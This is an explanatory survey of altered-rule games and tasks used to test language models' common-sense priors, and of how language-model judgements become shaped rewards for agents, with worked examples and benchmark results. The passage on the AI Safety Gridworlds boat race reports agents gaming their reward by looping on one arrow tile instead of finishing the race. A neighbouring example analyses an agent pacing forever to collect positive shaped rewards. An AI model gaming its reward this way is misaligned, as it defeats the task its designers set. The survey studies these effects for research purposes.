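# Altered-rule games and tasks as tests of language models' common-sense expectations

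## Common-sense expectations, altered rules and the question they test

In altered-rule tests, researchers change one or more rules of a familiar game or task so that ordinary expectations lead to bad choices, then measure how well a language model performs. A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it learns a good deal about the world, for example that lava burns, keys open doors and cows are a source of food. The tests help to show how far a model's success depends on a task being in its usual form.

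Crafter, which Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. It is played on a grid, and the player has to eat, drink, sleep, gather materials and make tools. Under the normal rules, trees yield wood, wood makes a table, and a player standing next to the table can turn more wood into a pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and only an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Cows wander harmlessly and are good to eat.

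In one world of the modified Crafter that Tang, Li and colleagues built for *Mars* (2024), mining stone with bare hands yields diamonds. In another, cows shoot arrows at the player and can't be eaten. Combining the two worlds makes a clearer example. A model relying on ordinary expectations would do badly in the combined world, even though each of its moves would make sense under Crafter's normal rules. It would walk past the stone, which is normally just an obstacle to a player without a pickaxe, and look for a tree to get wood for a table. But in the world with diamond-bearing stone, trees require an iron pickaxe, wood comes from grass, and a table requires two diamonds, which the model could have mined from the stone it ignored. Once hungry, it would approach the nearest cow and be shot, while avoiding the zombies, which are harmless and edible in the world with hostile cows.

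In this example, the normal game is the default world, where the rules match ordinary expectations. The version with diamonds in the stone and hostile cows is an altered world, where some of the game's rules have been changed so that those expectations mislead.

### Learning from reward

Much of the research on altered rules uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is the system that chooses what to do. At each moment the world is in some state, s, which in Crafter includes the map, the player's position, the inventory, and health, food, drink and energy levels. The agent picks an action, a, from the 17 available in Crafter, such as moving left, sleeping or placing a table. The dynamics of the world, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible next state,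 s′. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. Tang and colleagues award 1 point for each achievement unlocked, such as collecting a diamond or making a stone sword, and add or subtract 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost.

The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent seldom sees the whole state. In Crafter, for example, the map is 64 by 64 squares and the player sees a window of 7 by 9, so the policy has to work from partial observations.

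In these terms, both changes in the opening example alter the dynamics. The list of achievements and the reward for a diamond stay the same, but a different action now produces a diamond.

An agent that starts with no knowledge must discover all of this by trial and error. With 17 actions, there are about two trillion possible sequences of ten steps. Many of them lead to much the same result, but when reward comes only after a long and specific sequence, random variation is unlikely to find it, as Du, Watkins and colleagues note in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching new situations. This helps up to a point, but some worlds contain endless useless novelty. The standard example is a television that shows only static.

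### The common-sense prior

A language model offers another way to narrow the search. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

After the words "she took out the key and unlocked the", a model trained on ordinary English will give "door" a far higher probability than "cow", even though nobody programmed in a fact about keys. Choi, Cundy and colleagues argue in *LMPriors* (2022) that to predict the next token well across encyclopedias, news, books and scientific papers, a model needs implicit knowledge of what those texts describe.

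The common-sense prior is what a language model expects of objects and actions from its training, before any evidence from the task. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. *LaMPP* (2023) follows this statistical meaning closely. A prompt describes a possible arrangement of the world, the language model's probabilities are used to score its plausibility, and Bayes' rule combines that score with a separate model of the observations: p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y), where y is the hypothesis and x the observation. Other researchers use "prior" more loosely, for almost any judgement that a language model makes from its training alone.

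Bayes' rule also suggests how a good reasoner would act in an altered world. Let y be the hypothesis that stone yields diamonds, which has a tiny prior probability p(y). If the player hits a stone and a diamond appears in the inventory, one or two such events should overturn the prior, because they are very likely under y and almost impossible under the usual rules. But the player has to hit a stone to see this happen, and a low p(y) is a reason not to try.

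The effect of prior expectations is easiest to see in people. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy. They told players to finish it as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but not what the goal was or what earned a reward. They then made several versions that looked different but had the same underlying structure, and 120 people played each. Players took 1.8 minutes on average with the normal pictures, 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders, and around 20 minutes when every visual clue about objects was hidden. In another version, which is in effect an altered world for a human player, the deadly things looked like coins and ice cream while the key and the door looked like dangers. Players took 6.1 minutes on this version, longer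 than with the plain blocks, so a misleading expectation slowed them more than having no expectation.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to make out visually, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning program on smaller versions of them. Hiding what the objects meant did not significantly affect its performance. The program slowed down markedly only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to an assumption about visual similarity built into the design of its neural network. However, it needed about 4 million inputs on a simple introductory game, while people needed about 3,000.

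Language models bring some of the same advantage to a game. Du and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, text descriptions of situations in Crafter and asked what to do. Of its suggestions, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and possible in the game, while 16.4% violated common sense. Choosing verbs and nouns at random would often produce actions such as eating a zombie or drinking a tree. In text-based games, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) reports that action proposals from a fixed language model significantly reduced the amount of experience an agent needed. The survey of earlier work in *PriorZero* (2026) lists other uses, including choosing subgoals and guiding search through possible moves. Agents with such prior knowledge still have to explore, however, and Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient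 Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, found that many designs for agents built around language models struggle to do so.

A prior can also make players stop exploring too early. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot and a princess stood in a landscape with rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

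Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Choi and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, according to which all prediction methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of generating data. A method that gains on some problems must therefore lose on others, and methods that rely on common sense lose in altered worlds. So a model's early mistakes in an altered world are not in themselves evidence of a defect. The size of the loss matters more, as does whether it persists once the model has the new rule, or good evidence for it, in its prompt.

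### Who acts, and who has the rule

The common-sense prior can enter a game by two routes, and a finding about one need not hold for the other.

A language model may serve as an evaluator, which scores or compares another agent's actions or states but never moves the player itself. Du and colleagues use a language model this way to suggest goals that fit the current situation, and a separate policy earns reward for reaching them. The language model may instead be the agent, in which case it receives the situation as text, including nearby objects, health and inventory, and picks the next action.

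A mistaken expectation has different consequences when a language model evaluates another policy's actions than when it acts itself. Suppose an evaluator gives no credit for hitting stone with bare hands and full credit for walking to a tree. The policy that learns from these scores might still hit a stone by accident and receive the game's own reward for the diamond. It could then learn to repeat the action if that reward is large enough to outweigh the evaluator's scores. A language model that acts for itself has no separate policy to correct its mistake, and if it never tries the stone, it never gets a diamond. But it sees the results of its own moves, so several failed attempts on a tree give it evidence that something is wrong. An evaluator that receives only a description of one state and one action has no outcome to learn from.

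Tests also differ in how much information they give the model about the changed rules. A stated rule appears in the model's instructions, for instance as "mining stone yields diamonds", while a hidden rule is one the model must discover by acting. In intermediate cases, a prompt may warn that some rules differ from the usual game without identifying them, so each particular rule remains hidden.

When the prompt states the altered rule, the model only has to apply it. If the rule is hidden, the model must first try something that seems unwise given its prior expectations, then connect the result with that action, generalise from one stone to all stones, and change its plans. A failure may come from any of these steps, so it is harder to interpret than a failure under a stated rule. An evaluator takes no actions of its own, so it can discover a hidden rule only if it receives a record of what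 happened to the agent.

### The inference and its origin

Researchers change the rule to separate two explanations of a model's good performance in the default world. The model may have a general procedure that takes the rules as input and works out what follows, or it may recall what usually goes with that game or task. Both give the same answers in the default world. When only the rule changes, the general procedure should still work, but recall should keep producing the old answer, so performance that rests on recall should fall.

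*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses addition as an example. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a carry happens at nine, the same digits add up to 100. In both bases, the steps are to add each column and carry when it is full. A model that has learned these steps needs only the new base, while one that has learned the base-10 answers will tend to write 89. The paper treats a task as a function f_w from inputs to outputs, where w is the conditions under which the task takes place. It keeps f and the inputs the same, replaces the default w with a counterfactual one, and compares the model's accuracy under the two.

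The inference holds only if nothing else changed along with the rule. If the altered version is harder in itself, a model using a general procedure will also do worse on it. If the model has misread the new rule, its errors are little evidence of how it reasons, so Wu and colleagues add comprehension checks, which are short, separate questions about the rule. A model may also succeed because the altered version is itself familiar. All the models that Wu and colleagues tested added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because bases 8 and 16 are more common in text. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model to varying degrees.

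The comparison in its present form began with their study. Earlier researchers had already found that language models reason less well from premises that contradict common sense. Wu and colleagues extended the idea to 11 tasks, including programming in a version of Python that counts from 1, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a retuned guitar. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, in versions from 2023, mostly beat chance under the counterfactual conditions but did consistently worse than under the default ones. Newer systems have since replaced those models, so the size of the gap is now of historical interest. All 11 tasks were static, in that the prompt stated the rule and the test ended when the model answered. Later researchers made the comparison in interactive worlds. Tang and colleagues used their survival game, and Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues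 (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock–Paper–Scissors. In one variant of Rock–Paper–Scissors, Scissors beats Rock, while another keeps the usual order of the moves and changes the payoffs. Interactive tests can leave a rule hidden, and each wrong move changes the situation in which the model has to choose the next one.

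## How a language model's option probabilities become an agent's reward

An evaluator's expectations can affect play only through the numbers the policy receives during training. One simple way to get these numbers is to ask the language model a multiple-choice question about a situation and read the probability it gives to each answer. These probabilities become intermediate rewards, which the agent collects on the way to a goal in addition to the reward for reaching it. Adding intermediate rewards like these is known as reward shaping.

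### From a description to a reward

If a robot on a grid is about to step onto lava, a program first turns the state, or the state together with the action and its result, into text such as "The robot steps onto a square of lava." The evaluator receives only the prompt, so the wording matters a good deal. The word "lava" lets the model use what it has learned about lava. It could use very little of that knowledge if the text said "a square of type 4", much as plain blocks took away the human players' advantage in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

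The next part of the prompt is a request for a judgement, followed by the possible answers, here "good" and "bad". The program reads the probability that each of these words comes next, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the probabilities are 0.28 for "good", 0.52 for "bad", and 0.20 for words that don't answer the question. Dividing the first two by their total gives p = 0.28/0.80 = 0.35 for "good" and 0.65 for "bad".

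The researcher assigns each answer a value, and the reward is the average of those values weighted by the probabilities. With +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", this comes to

r_LM = (+1) · p + (−1) · (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A p of 0.35 therefore gives a reward of −0.3, an even split gives 0, and complete confidence gives +1 or −1. Without the division in the previous step, the reward would be 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24, which is closer to zero because the probability assigned to irrelevant words adds nothing to the reward.

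The program then adds this number to the task's own reward:

r_total(s, a) = r_task(s, a) + β · r_LM(s, a)

The researcher chooses the weight β, which is 1 in the simplest case. The policy learns only from r_total, which doesn't show whether a point came from reaching the goal or from doing something the evaluator rated as sensible.

The common-sense prior enters when the model assigns probabilities to the answers, and the later steps only carry it forward. People have some influence before that point, because they write the descriptions and often include example judgements in the prompt. They also decide how to convert the probabilities into rewards. An option probability measures how strongly the model expects one word over another, not how much harm an action does. If the model gives "bad" the same probability for stubbing a toe as for falling off a cliff, both produce the same reward.

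### LMPriors and the robot near water

Choi and colleagues built an early version of this process in LMPriors, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They tried it on Island Navigation, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of test environments by Leike, Martic and colleagues. A robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the surrounding water. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode, which can last at most 100 steps. The robot also receives its distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Island Navigation was originally designed to study safe exploration, which requires the robot to avoid the water even while it is learning.

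Choi and colleagues begin their prompt by explaining that it contains judgements about a navigation robot's decisions and that the robot is not waterproof. They give three examples, in which entering a blank square is neutral, entering one with a pit is bad and entering one with money is good. They then describe the robot entering a square that is in water (distance 0), close to it (1), neither close nor far (2) or far from it (3).

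With three answers instead of two, "good" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1. The added reward is therefore p(good) − p(bad), which equals 2p − 1 only when "neutral" gets no probability. GPT-3's answers produced rewards of −1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.95 for the four distances. Because "neutral" is an option, the −0.3 for a square close to water could come from a 35–65 split between "good" and "bad", or from a much milder judgment of 70% "neutral" and 30% "bad".

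Choi and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 steps with and without these rewards, repeating each run with 10 random seeds. The agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent entered the water 8278 ± 1079 times during training without the added rewards and 2917 ± 85 with them, a fall of about 65%. It found the optimal policy in both conditions, so the added rewards helped only during training.

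The result is weaker evidence about the model's prior than it may look, because the prompt already states that the robot isn't waterproof. GPT-3 still had to infer that such a robot should stay out of water and that being near water is a little risky, but not that water would damage the robot.

The task's own rewards also complicate the comparison. A robot that hasn't found the goal loses 100 points by wandering until the episode ends, but only 3 by walking into the water on its third step. If Choi and colleagues kept the original step penalty, their added rewards nearly remove this incentive to enter the water. The robot would lose 5 points over a hundred steps far from water, and 3.7 on a three-step walk through distances 2 and 1 into the water. Some of the fall in violations may therefore come from the smaller penalty for surviving rather than the added penalty for water, and a single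 shaped condition can't separate the two effects.

### When the danger is harmless

If someone waterproofs the robot and changes nothing else, the added rewards stay the same, because they depend only on the distance from water and the text of the prompt. To test the prior fairly, a researcher would also have to correct the prompt's sentence about waterproofing. Otherwise the evaluator is applying a false rule from its prompt, and its mistake shows little about its common sense.

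Even then, the loss in Island Navigation might be small. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) points out that moving away from the goal in this environment coincides with reaching the water. An agent that wrongly avoids harmless water may therefore still take the best route. The harm from a mistaken prior would show only on a map with a useful route through the supposed danger.

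A constructed example shows how much an agent can lose by avoiding harmless lava. Two lava cells lie in a straight line between the agent and a goal worth 1 point. The agent can reach the goal in 3 steps through the lava or in 9 steps around it (three up, three across and three down), because a wall fills the space in between. The discount factor is 0.95, and there are no other rewards. The return (the discounted total of rewards) is 0.95² = 0.9025 for the short route and 0.95⁸ = 0.6634 for the detour, so the agent should walk through the lava.

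Now add an evaluator that gives "good" a probability of 0.35 for stepping onto lava and is neutral about ordinary floor. Each lava cell carries a reward of −0.3, and the short route's return becomes

−0.3 + 0.95 · (−0.3) + 0.9025 = 0.3175

The detour still returns 0.6634, so the agent learns to take it. The two routes have equal returns when the reward per lava cell is −(0.9025 − 0.6634)/1.95, or about −0.123, which corresponds to p of about 0.44.

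| p for "good" on lava | Added reward per lava cell | Return through the lava | Return around it | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0.6634 | through |
| 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.6685 | 0.6634 | through |
| 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.6295 | 0.6634 | around |
| 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.3175 | 0.6634 | around |
| 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.8525 | 0.6634 | around |

An evaluator's p could rise from 0.05 to 0.43 after it reads that the lava is harmless, and the trained agent would still behave as before. A further increase of 0.01 would then change the agent's route. The threshold depends on the map and the rewards. If the goal were worth 2.5 points instead of 1, the short route would score higher even at p = 0.35, by 1.671 to 1.659.

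More training can correct the agent's estimate of how much reward an action brings, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator's mistake is part of the reward itself. Even if the agent crosses the lava a thousand times unharmed, each crossing still brings the penalty, so the detour is the best policy for the reward it receives.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding something harmless can mislead it even more than penalizing it for touching that thing. Consider the same map with harmless water in place of lava, together with Island Navigation's rewards and no discounting. The short route earns 50 − 3 = 47 points and the detour earns 50 − 9 = 41. Choi and colleagues' added rewards take 2 points from the short route for its two water cells, leaving 45, which is still more than 41. But two of the eight cells on the detour are at distance 2 from the water, and the other six are at distance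 3 or more. If everything beyond 3 counts as far, these cells add 2 · 0.6 + 6 · 0.95 = 6.9 points, which raises the detour's total to 47.9, above the short route's 45. The final step earns the same added reward on both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Positive rewards can also stop an agent from finishing. If each ordinary floor cell in the lava example gives a small reward c, and the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal, walking back and forth forever is worth c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c. Any c above 0.05 makes this better than stepping onto the goal. An evaluator only has to give "good" a probability of more than 0.525 on plain floor for this to happen. In Island Navigation, the penalty of 1 point per step prevents this, since the evaluator's reward can never exceed 1.

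The same collection of grid worlds shows the problem with a hand-written reward. In its boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn as many points by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing around the track. Both learning programs tested in *AI Safety Gridworlds* learned to do this instead of completing the race.

### Rewarding a change in potential

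Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. For a language-model evaluator, Φ(s) could be 2p − 1, where p is the probability of "good" for a description of the state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with the direct method. Adding Φ itself pays the agent for being in a state that looks good, while F pays it for an improvement.

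The guarantee follows from writing out the discounted sum of the added terms over an episode of N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two terms cancel. The same happens with every later state except the last, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

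In the lava example, let Φ be −0.3 on lava and 0 everywhere else. Stepping from the floor onto lava earns 0.95 · (−0.3) − 0 = −0.285. Moving to the second lava cell earns 0.95 · (−0.3) + 0.3 = 0.015, and stepping from there to the goal earns 0.3. With discounting, the three terms come to

−0.285 + 0.95 · 0.015 + 0.9025 · 0.3 = 0

The short route's return is again 0.9025. The evaluator is still just as wrong about lava, but the agent recovers the penalty when it leaves the lava.

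A wrong prior can slow learning because the agent must reach the other side to recover the lost reward. The University of Queensland's online textbook on reinforcement learning works through the updates for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate one-tenth of the way towards its new target. After the first step onto lava, the estimate for that action falls to −0.0285, while the estimate for stepping onto the floor remains 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate will now avoid the lava, except when it explores at random. It may take many random steps onto the lava before the reward for reaching the goal affects the estimate for the first step.

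The textbook also describes an equivalence that helps explain why a potential is safer than a direct reward. If Φ doesn't change during training, adding F has the same effect as using Φ to set the agent's initial estimates and leaving the rewards alone. The evaluator's opinion is then a first guess that experience can overwrite, much like a prior in Bayesian statistics. A directly added reward works more like new evidence for that opinion at every step, so experience never outweighs it.

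The guarantee requires Φ to depend only on the state, so an evaluator's action scores can't serve as Φ directly. F must use the same discount factor as the agent's objective. Φ must be 0 where episodes end, because otherwise γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the sum and the agent can gain by finishing in a state that the model scores highly. The argument above also applies to a Φ that stays fixed during training. The guarantee concerns the best policy, which the learner is sure to reach only if it keeps trying every action in every state. A training run that stops early can still leave the agent on the detour.

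*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than a potential-based one or a rescaling may make a suboptimal policy look best. Choi and colleagues added their four numbers directly, but the agent still found the optimal policy on that map. They mention the potential-based form as an option for anyone worried about suboptimal behaviour.

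### Other ways to get a reward from a model

Option probabilities show how strongly a model leans towards an answer. Other methods lose some of this information or put the prior somewhere else. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. The most direct is to have the model write a numerical score, which becomes the reward. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the model must choose the size of the reward as well as its sign.

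With pairwise preferences, the model sees two observations and picks the one that shows more progress towards a goal, or neither. A separate reward model, r_θ, then learns to reproduce many such choices through the formula

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r_θ(o₁)) / [exp(r_θ(o₁)) + exp(r_θ(o₂))]

If the language model prefers floor to lava in 65% of comparisons, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If it picks the floor every time, the labels don't show whether it was 55% or 99% sure. The formula determines only the differences between rewards, so researchers have to choose a zero point separately. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, but a constant bonus on every step can keep an agent from ever finishing.

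Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, used subgoal detection in a two-room game where the agent needs a key to open a locked door. A language model first breaks the task into subgoals, such as picking up the key, or takes a list of them from a person. It then reads the situation before and after an action and reports whether the action achieved a subgoal. Each achieved subgoal earns a bonus of 1.

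The model's prior expectations have little effect when it checks whether the agent now has the key, because both situations are in the prompt, but they can strongly affect its choice of the key as a subgoal. If the door in an altered world opened without a key, the model could detect every subgoal correctly and still reward the agent for fetching a key it didn't need. That reward would be 1, the same as for reaching the final goal. Pignatelli and colleagues say they consider the general case of shaping, in which the added reward need not preserve the optimal policy.

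Klissarov and colleagues also tested two methods that don't ask the model to judge each situation in words. In the first, the model writes a program that calculates the reward, so an assumption about lava would appear as a line of code that a person could find and delete. In the second, the reward is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the current situation and of a written goal. A mistaken association is much harder to find in these representations.

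The amount of computation a method requires strongly affects whether researchers can use it. Island Navigation needed only four judgements, one for each distance, while a complex game can produce billions of observations. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained agents for two billion steps in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes many events in short text messages. Their language model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, labelled about 810,000 messages per run, or roughly 0.04% of the number of steps. It ran on a separate machine so that the game could continue during labelling.

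Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the language model's judgments into rewards. In the simplest, the model labels a message "helpful" or "unhelpful" for making progress, and a table stores the label. The agent gets 1 when a message labelled helpful appears again and 0 when a message is unhelpful or not yet labelled. The second version trains a small classifier on the labels, so that similar messages can also be rewarded. The classifier outputs a probability, which the program converts to 1 if it exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. The third version uses pairwise preferences, as an earlier system called Motif did, and takes a running average of the rewards as the zero point. In all three, the program multiplies the result by a weight β and adds it to the game's reward.

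The first two versions never give a negative reward, so they couldn't penalize the lava in the constructed example, but they could still reward the detour. Zheng and colleagues set the weight β to 0.4 for the classifier on tasks where the game itself seldom gives a reward. With that weight and a goal worth 1, a single message marked "helpful" anywhere along the nine-step route would be enough to make the agent go around the lava.

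## How altered-rule tests are built and scored

In the constructed example, making the lava harmless changes only one fact about the world and leaves the map, the goal and the rewards the same. Most alterations in real tests change more than that. To attribute a model's mistakes to its common-sense prior, a researcher has to know what else the new rule changed and which wrong actions the model chose.

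### Kinds of rule change

The mildest change is to rename an object or action, which goes against the expectation that a word comes with a certain behaviour, for example that a thing called a key opens doors. But renaming alone may leave the best action unchanged. If a soccer team earns an ice cream instead of a point for each goal, the team with more goals still wins, and a model that ignores the new word gets the right answer. A model can also translate the new words back, solve the familiar problem and translate the result. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility for their logic task, where replacing "dogs" with "headphones" turns an ordinary argument into an absurd one. They suspect it helps explain why models did fairly well.

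Giving a familiar name the wrong role is a harder test, because relying on its usual meaning now leads to wrong answers. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, compared the two kinds of renaming. They gave models a short program and a full set of formal rules for the programming language, and asked them to work out the final value of each variable. In one version, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracted and < meant "greater than". In another, letters from the little-known Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, so models had to learn their meanings from the supplied rules. The table gives the percentage of short, human-written programs that each of four models got right. The last column gives results for the exchanged meanings when the rules were written in a different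 formal notation.

| Model | Usual meanings | New symbols | Exchanged meanings | Exchanged meanings, other notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |

Both altered versions force a model to consult the rules, but only the exchanged operators have an old meaning it can fall back on. The much larger drop for three of the models therefore suggests that the old meaning caused errors beyond those due to unfamiliarity. The comparison is inexact because the new symbols lengthen the median program from 81 tokens to 142, while exchanging the operators changes what the program does. For example, a loop meant to run while i < 10 may now never start. The last column gives another reason for caution, since QwQ went from 7% to 71% and o3-mini from 63% to 41% when only the notation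 of the rules changed.

Reversing an effect contradicts an expectation about what an object does, such as that lava burns or that cows are harmless. It can also easily upset a game's balance. If cows become dangerous and inedible and there is no other food, the player starves no matter what it believes about cows. The altered Crafter world with hostile cows avoids this by making zombies edible. A cruder method replaces a rule's conclusion with a random wrong answer and marks that answer as correct. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) did this with four existing sets of questions, and models mostly did significantly worse than with the true rules. So part of the benefit of reading a true rule came from knowledge the models already had.

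Researchers can also change which steps depend on which others. The altered Crafter world in which a table requires diamonds contradicts an expectation about the order of steps and also changes the number of steps. If players can collect diamonds from stone with their bare hands, one of Crafter's hardest achievements becomes almost effortless. The altered world may then be easier than the default one for a player who knows the rule, in which case a good score is weak evidence of reasoning.

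A change in payoffs, such as making the lowest score win, alters what counts as success but not how objects behave. The model's idea of a good move may therefore no longer hold. The side effects depend on whether the model is playing. An agent told that the lowest score wins should start missing on purpose, which changes the course of play. A model that only reads a report of a finished match just has to pick the lower total as the winner.

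### Absurd World

Writing altered worlds by hand is slow, and it's easy to change two things by accident. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) propose a way to generate them automatically. Their method breaks a familiar task into symbols (the people and things in it), actions (what those can do to each other) and rules (what follows from an action, and who wins). A story in that world consists of events, such as a team shooting and missing, and a sequence, the order in which they happen. A program can then exchange the roles of symbols, replace an action, change a rule or reorder the events.

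One example is a penalty shootout. Two teams shoot five times each, a hit is worth a point, and the higher total wins. A program fills in a written template with the rules and a commentary in which each shot is equally likely to hit or miss. It doesn't change the order of events, so every version requires the same small amount of counting. The model reads the rules and the commentary and names the winner, or both teams if they tie. The test measures only whether the model can apply a stated rule, since the model neither takes shots as an agent nor judges their quality as an evaluator.

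Albright and colleagues gave 14 models 100 matches under each of seven sets of rules. Five were cheap to use, seven cost more, and two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The averages over all 14 models were as follows.

| Change to the game | Effect on the winner | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 96.4% |
| A hit earns ice cream | none | 97.1% |
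| A hit earns a car | none | 96.3% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | none | 96.1% |
| The lowest score wins | reversed, except in ties | 95.2% |
| A miss earns the point | reversed, except in ties | 90.7% |
| A miss earns the point, and teams shoot a net at a ball | reversed, except in ties | 90.3% |

Three of the six alterations serve as controls because they make the prompt strange but can never change the winner. They hardly affected accuracy, so strangeness alone didn't confuse these models.

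The other three always produce the same winner as one another. Each team takes five shots, so the team with more misses also has fewer hits, and rewarding misses produces the same winner as letting the lowest score win. Yet models lost 5.7 percentage points when misses earned points and only 1.2 when the lowest score won. One possible reason is that a lowest-score rule lets the model count goals as usual and reverse the result at the end, while a point for missing requires it to depart from the usual scoring at every shot. The lowest-score rule may also be more familiar, since low scores win in golf.

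Results varied widely between models. Both reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, got every match right under every rule, so the shootout is too easy to separate stronger systems. Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% in the ordinary game to 48% when misses scored, which accounts for 2.4 points of the 5.7-point average drop. The more expensive models did worse than the cheaper ones, which mainly shows that price is a poor guide to ability.

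Albright and colleagues report how often each model was right, but not which wrong answers it gave. They also looked at entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, in six models from OpenAI and Google. Entropy was often higher when the answer was wrong, meaning the model was less certain. The researchers say in an appendix that this doesn't establish a bias towards the real-world rules, because the models could have been wrong by chance.

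### The controls

The most basic control is a default world with the same cases, wording and answer format as the altered world. The prompt for the default world should also state its rules, even though the model learned them in training. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B got 50% of the programs right with no rules in the prompt and 29% with the ordinary rules included. Someone who compared a default world without stated rules to an altered world with them would have wrongly attributed that 21-point drop to the altered rule.

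When a game changes on its own, one matched copy isn't enough to isolate the effect of an edit. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models built on the strategy game Freeciv, continues each saved position in four ways: an unedited rerun, a recheck of that rerun, a real intervention and a matched placebo. Comparing the unedited runs shows how far the game drifts without an edit, and the placebo shows how much of the difference comes from the act of editing.

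The altered world must also have a solution. In a game of tools and materials, a designer can check this by drawing an arrow from each requirement to whatever it unlocks and looking for loops. If a table needs diamonds, diamonds need an iron pickaxe and an iron pickaxe needs a table, the player can never get any of them. Tang and colleagues check that their altered Crafter worlds are solvable. These checks matter more when games are generated automatically. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), several frontier models proposed more than 2,000 games, but only 474 remained in the benchmark after the researchers built and reviewed them for solvability, clear rules and overall quality.

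Even a solvable game is a bad test if its written rules don't match the program that runs it. When a rulebook leaves out a detail, a sensible player fills the gap with the usual rule, and the scoring program may then count that as a failure to adapt. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of automatically composed strategy games, checks for such mismatches by having a model from another family rebuild each game from its rulebook alone and comparing the copy with the original. To test this method, the researchers planted rule changes in ten of the games, such as charging a cost one step late. The comparison caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged none of the harmless ones. Across the benchmark's 50 games, the full set of checks found one real bug, which affected about 1% of matches, and some gaps in the wording. Clarifying the wording moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

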